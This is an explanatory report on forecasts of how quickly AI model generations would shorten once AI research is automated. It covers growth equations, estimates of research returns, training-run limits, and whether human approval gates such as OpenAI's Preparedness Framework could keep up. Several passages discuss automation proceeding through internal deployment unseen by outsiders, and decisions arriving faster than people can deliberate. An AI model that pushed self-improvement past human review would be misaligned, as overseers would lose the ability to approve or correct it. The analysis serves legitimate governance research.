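# How fast AI development decisions would come once AI research is largely automated, and whether humans would still approve them

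## What the forecasts claim, and the clocks they compare

Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and development, from ideas and code to experiments and analysis, with little or no human labour. The leading AI companies are openly working towards it. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated researcher that can set its own questions. If such systems do most of the research behind their successors, the successors may arrive faster, and people may have less time to decide whether to train, use or release each one.

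Forecasts of how much AI development would speed up come in a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, years of progress take months. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration at least this large. In the stronger form, the time between model generations shrinks from about half a year to weeks, or even days.

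Both forms can be stated as multiples of the present pace. Two years of progress in six months is four times the present pace, so a generation that now takes six months would take about six and a half weeks. Three years in three months is twelve times the present pace, and the same generation would take 15 days. A generation every day would require about 180 times the present pace. Someone could therefore accept "years into months", which implies generations of a few weeks, and still think daily generations absurd.

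The idea behind these forecasts is older than the AI industry. Chan and colleagues cite a 1951 text by Alan Turing and a 1966 essay by the statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. His argument explains how machines could keep improving, but not how fast.

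The 2026 paper estimates how much AI progress could speed up. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems then do more and better research on the same hardware. Better software can be used in research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Using a growth equation that leaves out limits from computing power and data, they find that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and the result depends on recent estimates of research productivity continuing to hold.

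AI companies use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. Some apply it whenever AI helps improve models, and others only when the process is fully autonomous, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the report that the first kind has been going on for years, because researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Elon Musk was talking about the second kind when he said of xAI's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop". He expected full automation by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest.

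### From experiment to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and making one takes months. Researchers first test ideas about data, model design and training methods on small models and extrapolate from the results, because testing every idea at full scale would cost too much. They then pre-train the frontier model, using many chips to process a vast body of text as the model learns to predict it. Chan and colleagues say current frontier training runs can last three months or more.

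Post-training then turns the raw model into something useful. Part of it uses examples from human experts. In mathematics and coding, much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. A company can repeat post-training on the same pre-trained model and get a better system each time.

Developers test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, both during development and at the end of it. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, typically comes before release to customers. A model can therefore be working on its successor before anyone outside the company has seen it. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen this way without outsiders noticing.

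Decisions link these stages, and some of those decisions have an approval gate, a point at which work may not proceed until a named human or body agrees. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one such gate. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. A model that reaches the level of dangerous capability OpenAI labels "High" must have safeguards in place before deployment. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

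Two further quantities determine whether a gate works. Decision tempo is how often consequential decisions in AI development arise, and how long each stays open before events settle it. The choice to stop a training run, for example, stays open only until the run ends. Deliberation time is how long a person or body needs to understand a question, weigh it and decide. If a committee needs three weeks to decide a question that must be settled within one, it can still sign the form, but it hasn't really made the decision. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring "an unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions" about training and deploying ever more capable systems.

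### Release dates, training runs and gains in capability

When people say that AI models now arrive every few weeks, they usually mean the release interval, the calendar time between a company's model releases, regardless of how much the models improve. The forecasts use a different clock, the time it takes to make a fixed gain in capability. A third is the length of a training run. In 2026 these three times differed greatly.

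Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 39 days later. Claude Opus 5.5 followed 21 days after that, on 22 September, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic released at least eight models between 9 June (Fable 5) and 9 November (Fable 5.2), or about one every three weeks. Across the industry, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog round-up of vendors' announcements, lists eight new model names from four companies between 9 and 18 November.

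Capability rose much more steadily. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. Epoch fitted a straight line through the 13 models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. At that rate, the line would reach about 165 at the start of September 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 166. The frontier therefore rose 16 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 15 a year.

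Many releases add little or nothing to the frontier because they serve other purposes. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* describes how Anthropic sells several tiers side by side, with Haiku and Sonnet for less demanding work, Opus for most tasks and Fable for the hardest. A new Opus released after a new Fable is therefore a different product and need not be a successor. Opus 5 scored slightly lower on Epoch's index (161.6) than Fable 5 had six weeks earlier (162.5), although the margins of error overlap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) says that Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, performs close to the older Opus 4.8 at a lower price. Sometimes two names cover one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the pair as the same model with different levels of safeguards.

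Even a release at the top of the range can mainly offer lower cost. The day after Fable 5.1 was released, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran it on programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. It solved 58 of 63 runs, as many as Opus 5, for $75 rather than $120. Because both models solved 92% of runs, the test left little room for a more capable model to score higher, so the tie is weak evidence about general capability. The lower cost would still have given customers good reason to switch.

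A gain of a fixed number of points on the index takes far longer than the interval between model releases. GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, scored 155.1, and Fable 5 reached 162.5 on 9 June 2026, a gain of 7.4 points in 180 days. Anthropic alone released five models in that period.

A company could produce models every three weeks, even if a training run takes three months, by repeating post-training or overlapping runs. OpenAI pointed to repeated post-training in 2025, when it said that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, allowing more frequent deployments. With overlap, a company that starts a three-month run every six weeks will finish a model every six weeks. But each run is about half over when the previous one ends, so the newly finished model cannot help plan it. The length of a run can therefore matter more to a feedback loop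 than the number of runs under way.

### The six-month generation

A model generation here means the gain in capability that takes six months (182 days) at a stated reference pace. Using this fixed step makes forecasts easier to compare. The speed-up, S, is the pace of AI progress divided by the reference pace, so a generation takes 182/S days.

| Speed-up (S) | Time for one generation | Time for a year's progress at the reference pace |
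|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 days (six months) | 12 months |
| 2 | 91 days (three months) | six months |
| 5 | 36 days | 73 days |
| 10 | 18 days | about five weeks |
| 26 | 7 days | two weeks |
| 182 | 1 day | two days |

The fourth row is the tenfold case of Chan and colleagues. By the second row, a generation is no longer than a single three-month training run, so it can't fit a full new run of that length followed by testing. Mistaking a release interval for a generation would exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic's three-week release interval would imply a speed-up of nearly nine, even though the index stayed close to its existing trend that year.

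Six months is only one possible unit, and the amount of progress it represents depends on the measure. On Epoch's index, it is about seven points. Another common measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled human. Chan and colleagues note that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024, which means it quadruples in six months. Epoch AI used both measures, along with two others, in an April 2026 report on whether progress had accelerated, but the measures may not keep moving together.

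A fixed gain on an index also does not mean a fixed gain in useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The reference pace needs as much care as the unit, because it differs between sources. Chan and colleagues measure against the pace of 2026, and their equation covers only software progress, while Epoch's index also includes growth in computing power. If software accounts for half of current progress and computing power for the other half, a tenfold acceleration in software alone would multiply the overall pace by 5.5, and a generation would take 33 days rather than 18.

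By OpenAI's definition, AI self-improvement becomes "Critical" when a model is a superhuman research scientist, or when it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. But 2024 contains two trends. For models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced in September of that year, Epoch finds a rise of only 6 points a year. Five times that is 30 points a year, barely more than double the newer trend of about 14. Five times the newer trend would be 70.

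OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, but the size of that step depends on which version of o1 is used. Epoch's figures put it at 4.4 points from the full o1 of December 2024 and 11.3 points from the preview version of September 2024. Gaining 4.4 points in four weeks would be about four times as fast as the trend since 2024, and gaining 11.3 would be more than ten times as fast. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no working definition of a generational improvement and no measure of equivalence between releases. The critique proposes a halt when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months.

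The ambiguity matters in practice because OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra one level below, at "High" for self-improvement, making it the company's first externally released model to reach that level, according to safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Regulators would face the same difficulty if they set a speed limit on capabilities growth, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, suggests governments consider. Such a limit would have to specify both the size of the gain and the period it applies to. A cap on the number of releases would not be enough, since a company could comply with it while its internal models improved rapidly.

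## How growth models turn automated research into shorter generations

The forecast of a tenfold pace within about a year and a half comes from a short growth equation. Economists wrote it to describe how research raises productivity across a whole economy, and forecasters later adapted it to research that produces more researchers. The equation predicts when generations would shorten to a few weeks and, if extended, to a day. The reliability of those dates depends on two exponents and on how long the equation keeps describing real research.

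### The feedback loop, step by step

If an AI system could do every task in AI research, the company that owned it could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run a workforce of about 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ. They say the number could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the tokens needed for a day's research. They put the second figure at about 500,000, which is what models produced on one set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day.

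The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's, which may not be true at first. Eth and Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an early system might compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

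Automated researchers look for better software, which includes training methods, data and the tools around a model. Each improvement lets the same chips run more of these researchers, or more capable ones, to look for the next improvement.

Diminishing returns counteract this speed-up. Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, and Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where maintaining a constant rate of progress has required more and more research labour. Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work.

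Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how these forces compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the number of papers required triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

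If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, fit within eight months. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, and it holds a constant pace if the number exactly doubles.

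*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes how human population growth once followed the accelerating pattern. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people meant more farmers and also more people thinking of better ways to farm. The paper stresses that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, which flattens as the system nears some limit.

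### The equation and the condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues put the two forces into one line:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) define it by example: if 2025 models need a third of the computing power that 2024 models needed for the same performance, software quality has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises, and E is the effective amount of research labour.

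The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. At β = 1, a workforce of constant size adds the same amount to A every month, so each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last.

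Full automation makes labour (E) proportional to software (A), so E = kA, where k is a constant. This holds exactly if every improvement reduces the compute needed to run the systems, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same compute. If improvements make the systems more capable instead, the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, and concede that the assumption is questionable.

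Replacing E with kA gives dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives software's proportional growth rate, cA^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. This ratio is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles.

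### Where the estimates of r come from

Chan and colleagues take their exponents from Ho and Whitfill's analysis for Epoch AI, which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and measured results using existing estimates of how fast the software had become more efficient. They then found the values of r that best fitted both.

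The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which the loop fades.

Ho and Whitfill think the data are poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, relies on a type of connection that came largely out of computer vision. They also have only a single average growth rate for results, without yearly figures.

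Their second approach used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025, which imply an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold. This measure has the opposite fault to some extent, because it leaves out academic research, where staff and computing power probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

Estimates for other kinds of software vary widely. Epoch's central estimates, which Eth and Davidson collect, include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of these is a close proxy for research on frontier models, but the spread is a reason not to rely on any one field.

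### From a tenfold pace to a generation a day

Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. The next three doublings take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months.

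The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after eight and a half doublings, which the paper rounds up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months in total.

The paper does not report the dates below, which extend its arithmetic with the same exponents. Because each doubling takes 0.763 times as long as the one before, even an endless series of them would take only about 19 months (4.5 divided by 1 − 0.763). At any point, the time left in the series is 19 months divided by the current speed-up, so a speed-up of S arrives after 19(1 − 1/S) months.

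| Months after full automation | Speed-up over today's software pace | Time for one generation | Software quality, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | six months | 1 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 91 days | 6 times |
| 15.2 | 5 | 36 days | 60 times |
| 17.1 | 10 | 18 days | 370 times |
| 18.3 | 26 | 7 days | 4,200 times |
| 18.9 | 182 | 1 day | 620,000 times |

Half of the 19 months pass before the pace doubles. At that point a board would see a new generation about every three months, which is uncomfortable but familiar. It would then have less than eight months until generations took 18 days. Going from weekly to daily generations would take another 19 days.

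Generations shorten to one day about three days before the equation predicts infinitely good software. Nobody expects that prediction to come true, so the forecast of one-day generations comes from the part of the curve where the model is least reliable. Economists have tested equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues say that the equations break down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ho and Whitfill add that nothing in the equation limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. They argue that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

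The philosopher Toby Ord examines the mathematics behind this breakdown in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He argues that the vertical line the curve approaches marks a date by which some force missing from the model must have taken over. The curve could still fit well for a while before then, and software could improve a great deal in that time.

Ord also shows that the blow-up depends on the form of the equation. A is certain to become infinite at a finite date if it grows in proportion to A raised to a fixed power above 1. If it instead grows in proportion to A × log A, progress is still faster than exponential, and the pace grows exponentially, but A never becomes infinite. If such a curve also reached the tenfold pace at month 17.1, it would reach weekly generations at about month 24 and daily ones at about month 39, nearly 20 months later than in the table. Two models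 can therefore give similar dates for turning "years into months" but very different dates for reaching daily generations.

His other result is that growth can't become infinite in a finite time if each cycle of the feedback loop, from one system to the successor it helps to build, takes at least some fixed minimum time. This holds however large the gain per cycle, because only a limited number of cycles fit into a finite period. The gains could still be enormous. But a forecast that uses the steepest part of the curve assumes that the cycle time keeps shrinking towards zero, and long training runs are an obvious reason to doubt that.

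### How much the dates move

Even the tenfold date, which comes well before the blow-up, is sensitive to r. With β held at 1.01, it moves from 17 months to about 31 if r is 1.2, and to about nine if r is 1.9. The low end of the interval for language models gives about seven years, and the high end about five months. The pace accelerates at all of these values, but a company or government would be unlikely to prepare for them in the same way. If r is below 1, the pace falls with every doubling and the tenfold date never comes.

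The value of λ is also a problem, which can't be seen from r alone. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by about 2.6. Growth theory normally puts λ at 1 or less, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call estimates above 1 unrealistic. They say the data can't determine the exponents separately, and they hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

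The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the dates also depend on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is lowered to 1, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months. If λ is 0.6, the value used in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, it takes about 37 months. Someone could therefore accept the central estimate of r and still reasonably expect the tenfold pace to take twice as long as in the worked example.

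### Rising computing power and the bias in r

All these estimates come from years in which AI companies added chips very quickly. Since the number of researchers grew at the same time, some of the progress credited to them may have come from the chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low computing power. In a software feedback loop, the stock of chips stays roughly the same, so the true r would be lower than the historical estimates.

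The size of the reduction is a matter of judgement. Eth and Davidson first put r at roughly 1 to 4, then cut this to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill try a standard formula that gives computing power a weight of two thirds in research, which divides every estimate by three and leaves them all below 1.

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because more efficient training also yields more capable systems, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Finally, they lower it to 3 because researchers would no longer get more computing power for experiments every year.

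The next reduction in r corrects for the bias directly. New hardware lets researchers find methods that work only at the new scale, and these easy discoveries would stop if the hardware stopped growing. OpenAI once measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance, which should largely exclude such discoveries, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch's broader method gave a doubling time of nine months. Multiplying r by 9/16 lowers it to 1.7. A final reduction, for discoveries that people and weaker AI systems will have made before full automation, lowers it to 1.2.

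The result is close to the starting point of 1.4 only because adjustments of about threefold in each direction nearly cancel. A modest change to any of them would put r below 1. Applying only the 9/16 correction to the average r in the worked example, for instance, would lower it from 1.39 to 0.78.

The true value of r could also be higher than estimates from historical data. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and that many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case the equation would undervalue gains in capability.

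Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate progress by itself if people did nothing to slow it. Davidson and Houlden estimate about 60%.

### How large the first jump would be

The worked example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the immediate jump in pace that millions of automated researchers would probably cause. That jump could matter more than r.

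A jump can make progress fast even if the feedback loop then weakens. In Eth and Davidson's example, full automation cuts the doubling time of software to one month, but r is only 0.7, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last: 41 days for the second, then 55, 74 and 100. Software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. This gain is perhaps similar to the yearly gain from software and hardware together when they wrote, and it would come from systems already able to replace AI researchers.

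*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post by Greenblatt and Lifland, is an attempt to estimate the jump by comparing three imaginary companies. Each gets the same total computing, 10 million chip-years on Nvidia's H100, but a different amount of human effort.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
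| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a frontier company | a normal mix | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp is an ordinary frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company once it has 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they each get 50 years of working time per calendar year. Few people have an intuition for how much such a company would achieve.

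SlowCorp, which has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, no star researchers and only a week to work, is easier to imagine. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output, which makes it at least ten times as productive. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar or larger, so they expect a similar gain, with a best guess of about 20 times. If software progress sped up that much, a generation would take nine days from the start, even without further acceleration.

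The argument assumes that adding research labour speeds up progress roughly as much as removing it slows progress down. The post lists several reasons this may not hold. In one example, a farmer who grows wheat on a fixed area of land would lose the crop with a hundredth of the water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. If companies have already balanced their spending on researchers and chips, extra research labour may be like the extra water. In reply, the post argues that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, without any sign that the field depends on a narrow balance between the two.

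The most damaging answer seems to come from a commenter on the post, who argues that SlowCorp fails partly because its conditions change suddenly. Researchers adapted their methods as computing power grew over many years, but SlowCorp has to use methods designed for other conditions and can't even finish a normal training run in its week. AutomatedCorp faces no comparable shock, because its staff have decades to adapt. The fair comparison would be with a SlowCorp whose whole field had developed with very little labour and a great many chips. The commenter has no idea how fast AI would progress in such a world, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

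Others in the discussion question which input is scarce. If progress depends on experiments close to the size of a full training run, the ten-million-fold growth is irrelevant, because full training runs grew along with it. Another commenter suspects that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and puts the gain closer to ten than 20. The thought experiment challenges anyone who believes both that fewer, slower researchers would cripple today's companies and that far more, faster ones would hardly help, but it cannot measure how much they would help.

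### A simulation with a jump and a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden combine the jump, the feedback loop and an upper limit on how good software can get. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Computing power stays constant. They then run many simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities from these ranges:

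- **Initial jump in software progress:** 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research effort (r):** 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the limit:** 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, with a median of 11.
- **Effect of doubling the researchers who work in parallel:** the pace itself doubles 0.15 to 0.6 times, with a median of 0.3.

Davidson and Houlden based their range for the jump on several estimates. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that imply a tenfold jump in software progress. Their estimates of the separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a 28-fold jump in total. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold jump. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easy gains before full automation.

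The distance to the limit is the most speculative input, and they say much of their estimate is guesswork. They guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They then list ways human learning itself falls short of the best possible, such as too little data and slow communication between people.

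In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress begins to slow. Progress accelerates only slightly before then. With median values, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first, compared with 24% less in the worked example of Chan and colleagues. Most of the speed in a typical run therefore comes from the large initial jump. Chan and colleagues instead assume no initial jump and no ceiling, and growth in their model blows up at the end.

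The first three columns below give their results. The last converts them into six-month generations, again measured against the pace before 2025.

| Total AI progress | Achieved within | Probability | Average time for one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | about 60% | 61 days or less |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | about 40% | 20 days or less |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | about 20% | 18 days or less |
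| 10 years or more | 4 months | about 10% | 6 days or less |

These are years of total progress, from software and hardware together, although the simulation improves only the software. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, so three years of total progress equals six years of software progress. AI has also advanced faster since 2024 than before, so the same gains would be smaller multiples of the 2026 pace.

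On these numbers, generations of a few weeks are a serious possibility, and a pace of about one generation a week has roughly a one in ten chance of lasting four months. Daily generations are beyond the range these numbers cover. Davidson and Houlden say that even a thirtyfold pace, averaged over a year, would require a major change in how AI works or implausibly large gains in efficiency.

The main result holds under two variations of the model. Allowing for the time to retrain each new system barely changes the probabilities. Having AI's contribution grow gradually before full automation raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 20% to about 30%, partly because that version starts with a higher r and a more distant limit.

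These estimates are less precise than they may look. A reader of the paper's version on the forum LessWrong complained that half the inputs to its estimate of the jump came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden themselves call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The results also depend on the choice of formula. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses one in which a fixed stock of chips would limit the speed-up to about thirtyfold even with unlimited AI labour. The simulation's formula has no such cap.

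Davidson and Houlden also assume that the company they simulate never pauses for people to understand a development, check its safety or assess the legal risk. Their probabilities therefore describe how fast research could go if nobody had to approve it. A company that held each generation for a three-week review before starting work on the next could not produce one every 18 days, whatever the value of r.

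## What limits how short a model generation can get

The growth equation assumes that better software takes effect as soon as an AI researcher finds it. In practice, a company has to run experiments, train the next model and test it. Some of these steps take time no matter how many researchers the company has.

### The length of a training run

In 2025 Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI estimated from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. They expected this growth to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A company that starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake one that started early.

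A simple rule reproduces Epoch's central estimate of 8.6 months. Suppose a company can't change its chips or methods during a training run, and the two together improve at a continuous rate of g per year. A run that must end on a given date then achieves the most if it lasts 1/g years. Epoch assumes methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and 1/g is 8.6 months.

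Epoch doesn't apply this reasoning to automated research, but it can easily be extended. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use, the longest sensible training run is about five and a half months. If efficiency improves ten times as fast, the limit is 19 days. A company in an intelligence explosion would want short runs, since a model trained for three months would be built with outdated methods.

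But a 19-day run does only about a fifth of the computation of a 90-day run on the same chips, so more efficient methods have to make up the difference. As an illustration (not a published estimate), suppose a company wants to train an equally capable model in seven days instead of 90. It would need a 13-fold gain in training efficiency, or 3.7 doublings, which would take about 17 months at 4.5 months per doubling. Because the company would have used all of that gain to shorten the run, its models would be no more capable than before.

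A gain of that size would come from many small ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to reduce the training time of language models by 1%. About 250 such gains, compounded, would shorten a 90-day run to a week.

A company would more likely split its gains between shorter training runs and more capable models. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much this would slow the acceleration. In its central case without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to halve the length of its training runs. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace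 takes about 20% longer.

Retraining has a larger effect when the feedback loop is stronger. With the exponents Chan and colleagues use, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software, and retraining would raise that number to 3.6. The tenfold pace would then arrive about 23 months after full automation instead of 17.

This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden change, in which software progress is already about ten times faster than today but the first run is still long. The table gives the number of months until software quality becomes infinite in the model.

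| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The infinite endpoint is unrealistic, so the comparison between columns matters more than the dates. Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that the explosion would probably last more than ten months unless training runs had already shortened to a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining were large. Some of the computation in a run has to happen in sequence, and if that kept companies from using efficiency gains to shorten runs, the delay would be much longer.

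### Improving a model without retraining it

A company can also improve a model without pre-training a new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, having it reason step by step, and picking the best of many answers. For each technique, the paper estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement on the same test.

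Most of the techniques improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a fivefold gain equals about ten months of progress. Any extra training typically used less than 1% of the original run's computing power, which for a 90-day run is less than a day on the same chips.

These results are from 2023, before reasoning models, and many of the gains were narrow. Training on human feedback improved how well InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, followed instructions as much as a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but brought no gain on many other language tests. Choosing the best of 100 answers to maths problems made one model about 200 times as expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues drew on other researchers' results and ran no experiments. They say it is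 unclear how much the techniques could improve models when combined.

Ord doubts that improvements of this kind could sustain a feedback loop by themselves. An AI agent might take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the program that organises its work and connects it to tools. But if the underlying model never changes, he expects the gains to run out quickly. Post-training could therefore produce several fast generations between pre-training runs, but probably not an endless series.

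### Experiments need chips

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu ask whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Extra researchers might design smaller and better experiments, in which case labour and computing power are substitutes. If the two are complements, extra researchers achieve little without more computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. When σ is zero, more labour adds nothing unless computing power grows with it.

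Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This implies a σ of about 2.6, so a software feedback loop could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

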